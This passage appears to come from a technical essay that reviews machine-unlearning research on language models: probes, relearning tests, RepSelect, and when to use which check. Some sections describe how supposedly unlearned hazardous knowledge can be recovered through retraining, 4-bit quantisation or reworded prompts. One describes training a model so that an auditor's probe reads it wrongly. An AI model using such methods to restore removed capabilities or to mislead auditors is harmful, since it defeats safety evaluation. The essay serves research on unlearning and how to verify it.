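Even a reliable probe result would not show whether the model can recite the text. At depth four, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the residual stream. The gap there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting, and each memorised token kept on average at least 89% of its earlier probability. The model can therefore recite without most of the signal that the probe detects, and the signal can survive when recitation stops. A probe that works on unseen texts must rely on something that memorised texts have in common, perhaps a sign of familiarity,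 so it need not detect the wording of any particular passage.

Probe readings are also hard to compare between shallow and deep edits. Updating the last layer doesn't change any earlier activations, so a probe on those layers gives the same reading as before. Updating a value matrix in layer 1 changes the activations in every later layer, which could lower the reading without erasing any memorised text.

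A probe can also fail in a way that looks like successful removal. Rupa and Andy developed a training method that pushes memorised and control texts together along the direction the probe reads. After this training, in one test on Pythia-70M, a new probe got every answer wrong at the deepest layer. An accuracy of zero is as informative as an accuracy of 100%, because an auditor can reverse the answers. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

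### Relearning compared with learning

Retraining a model on a passage can restore the passage or teach it again from scratch. Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then testing it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. If those other facts return, they must have survived unlearning, because the retraining did not supply them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) notes that attackers could recover supposedly unlearned facts this way.

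The same design would suit memorised passages. Researchers could make a model unlearn 100 unrelated passages, retrain it on 50 and test whether it can recite the rest. They would need to do the same with a model not previously trained on any of the passages, to measure how many of the tokens a model can guess without having memorised them.

Rupa and Andy report one relearning test that includes value matrices. They edited different parts of their small model to suppress the secret, then trained the model directly on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 90%.

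| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP | 3 |
| Embeddings | 2 |

The edit to the value matrix was the quickest to reverse, which counts somewhat against the idea that W_V holds the memory. But the differences are only one or two steps, and the unedited model's result is puzzling because it could already recite the secret. The direct test also didn't include a model that had never learned the secret, and a small network might learn a short sentence this quickly anyway. When the researchers retrained the edited model for 50 steps on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%.

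### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define two outcomes by comparing performance at three points. Let E_0 be performance on the forget set before unlearning, E_u performance after unlearning and E_r performance after brief retraining:

- Forgetting is reversible if E_u is far below E_r, and E_r is close to E_0.
- It is irreversible if E_u and E_r are close together, and both are far below E_0.

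For targeted removal, they also require performance on the retain set and unrelated data to stay near its original level, because otherwise a ruined model would count as a success.

They tested six unlearning methods on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, using scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows accuracy for gradient ascent, with retraining on the forget set. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

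| Removal requests and learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 0.000005 | 60.3% | 76.9% | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| 100 requests, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 100 requests, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The second row shows that a low score can be misleading, because the model seemed to have lost nearly everything but retraining restored it. The forgetting in the third row is irreversible only because the high learning rate destroyed the model. None of the reported Yi-6B runs achieved lasting forgetting that was limited to the forget set.

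The recovery figures still don't measure how much of the memorised text survived. After retraining, accuracy on the forget set exceeded its original level in several runs and reached 83.8% in two of them, so the retraining also taught the model something. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the data would show how much. Xu and colleagues report that training on unrelated data can also restore performance, which is better evidence that the text survived because unrelated data can't supply it.

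Their analysis also suggests that forgetting can be shallow because small changes near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its earlier features almost intact. Late layers could therefore look like effective places to edit if a developer measures only immediate forgetting. KUnBR is designed to avoid this shallow forgetting by training each group of layers inside a copy of the original model.

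### Choosing directions that resist relearning

If ordinary updates are easy to reverse, one remedy is to change different directions within each matrix. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that most unlearning methods change directions that the forget set shares with other text. These changes damage general ability, and retraining naturally reverses them.

For an MLP matrix, the gradient is a sum over the tokens t of the text:

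∇W = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ

Here a_t is the matrix's input at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Some input directions often recur in the forget set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions for the biology texts corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", while weaker ones corresponded to narrower technical content. The 50 strongest directions in one layer also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in the retain set's activations.

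RepSelect finds up to 512 of the strongest directions v_i from the gradient of the forget set, each with a strength λ_i. It then shrinks the input along each of them:

a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i)(a · v_i)v_i

The weakest of these directions has strength λ_min and stays unchanged. A direction ten times as strong shrinks to a tenth of its original size. RepSelect treats the output gradients the same way, then makes a single update with what remains. Before computing the gradients, it trains a temporary adapter on the forget set so that knowledge or behaviour the model normally suppresses becomes active.

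The researchers compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method before the model's predictions on Wikipedia text drifted beyond a fixed limit, then retrained each model on related material that excluded the test items. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the drop in answer probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competing method. For biology questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability per answer token was 0.017 before retraining and at most 0.033 after.

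The ratios are large partly because the other methods caused so little forgetting. On the biology questions, NPO and RMU barely reduced the answer probability within the limit, even before retraining. RepSelect's effect was uneven. In one case, on harmful answers about animals, the reduction that survived retraining was only 13% per token.

Small reductions in each token's probability compound over a passage. If every token in a 50-token passage kept 87% of its original probability, the passage as a whole would keep only about 0.1%. It might then almost never appear in sampled output, even though the model was still close to reciting it. A relearning test for passages should therefore record the probability of each token as well as the number of exact matches.

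RepSelect changes only MLP matrices, and its developers leave the key and value matrices to future work, so its results provide no evidence about W_V. They do suggest that the choice of directions within a matrix can matter for lasting removal. The choice of directions also mattered when Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by removing rarely used ones. The choice of components may matter too, since *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) reports that the durability of edits differed starkly depending on the method used to locate the components.

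### Recovery without retraining

Sometimes the missing material returns without any retraining. Rounding FOM-UL's weights to 4 bits nearly doubled the overlap with the forgotten text. After researchers switched off value neurons in Stable Diffusion, altered text inputs recovered nearly all the copied images. For language models, Microsoft researchers report in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) that changed questions and strategic prompts exposed information that standard tests had missed. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

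In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They found that most of the tested methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. One test compares the probabilities a model gives to the answers of a multiple-choice question, instead of asking the model for a letter. On this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

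Shone and Dunlap describe some of the unlearning as working like a backdoor, in which certain input triggers a learned response. An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), found something similar for RMU, which mostly worked by filling the residual stream with disruptive signals when the text concerned a hazardous topic. Removing those signals restored much, but not all, of the knowledge.

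These results are about facts. Ranking the right answer above three others requires far less information than reproducing 50 tokens in order, so a model could keep the fact and lose the wording. A model might also recite a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a single small store is unlikely for most facts.

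Useful variations of the test for a memorised passage include longer prefixes, prefixes from other parts of the text, small changes of wording and repeated sampling. As with the image generators, any search for prompts needs a control of comparable passages that the model did not see in training.

### Which goal needs which check?

Hiding the text is sometimes enough. A publisher may only want a chatbot to stop reproducing a book, and whether some trace of the book remains in the weights makes little practical difference to readers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes privacy and data removal from the use of unlearning to control dangerous capabilities. The right test depends on the goal of unlearning and on who will have access to the weights.

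| Goal | Main check | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a hosted model from reproducing a copyrighted passage | Extraction with varied prompts and repeated sampling | Similar passages the model never saw |
| Stop a hosted model from revealing a private detail | The same, plus direct and reworded questions | Guesses by a model that never saw the detail |
| Release a model's weights without the passage or detail | Extraction after quantisation and retraining | A model that never saw the material |
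| Remove the influence of someone's data | Tests of whether the data was in the training set, plus relearning | A model retrained without the data |
| Prevent recovery of hazardous knowledge from released weights | Retraining on related facts, then testing others | The original model and, if possible, one that never had the knowledge |
| Show that a particular block held a passage | Relearning after edits to that block and to others of equal size | The same edits for passages planted in known places |

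For the first two goals, a developer who controls access could also filter the model's output without changing any weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the filter, quantise the model or retrain it. Even a company that hosts its own model may need to consider the effects of fine-tuning, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that memorised books can resurface when a model is later trained on other material.

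The legal question may also depend on the weights rather than the output. If a court treats a model as containing a copy of a work, as the Munich court did with song lyrics, stopping extraction may not be enough. Even then, a probe that detects familiarity would be poor evidence that the model still contains the work, but recovering the work's exact words from the model would be much harder to dispute.
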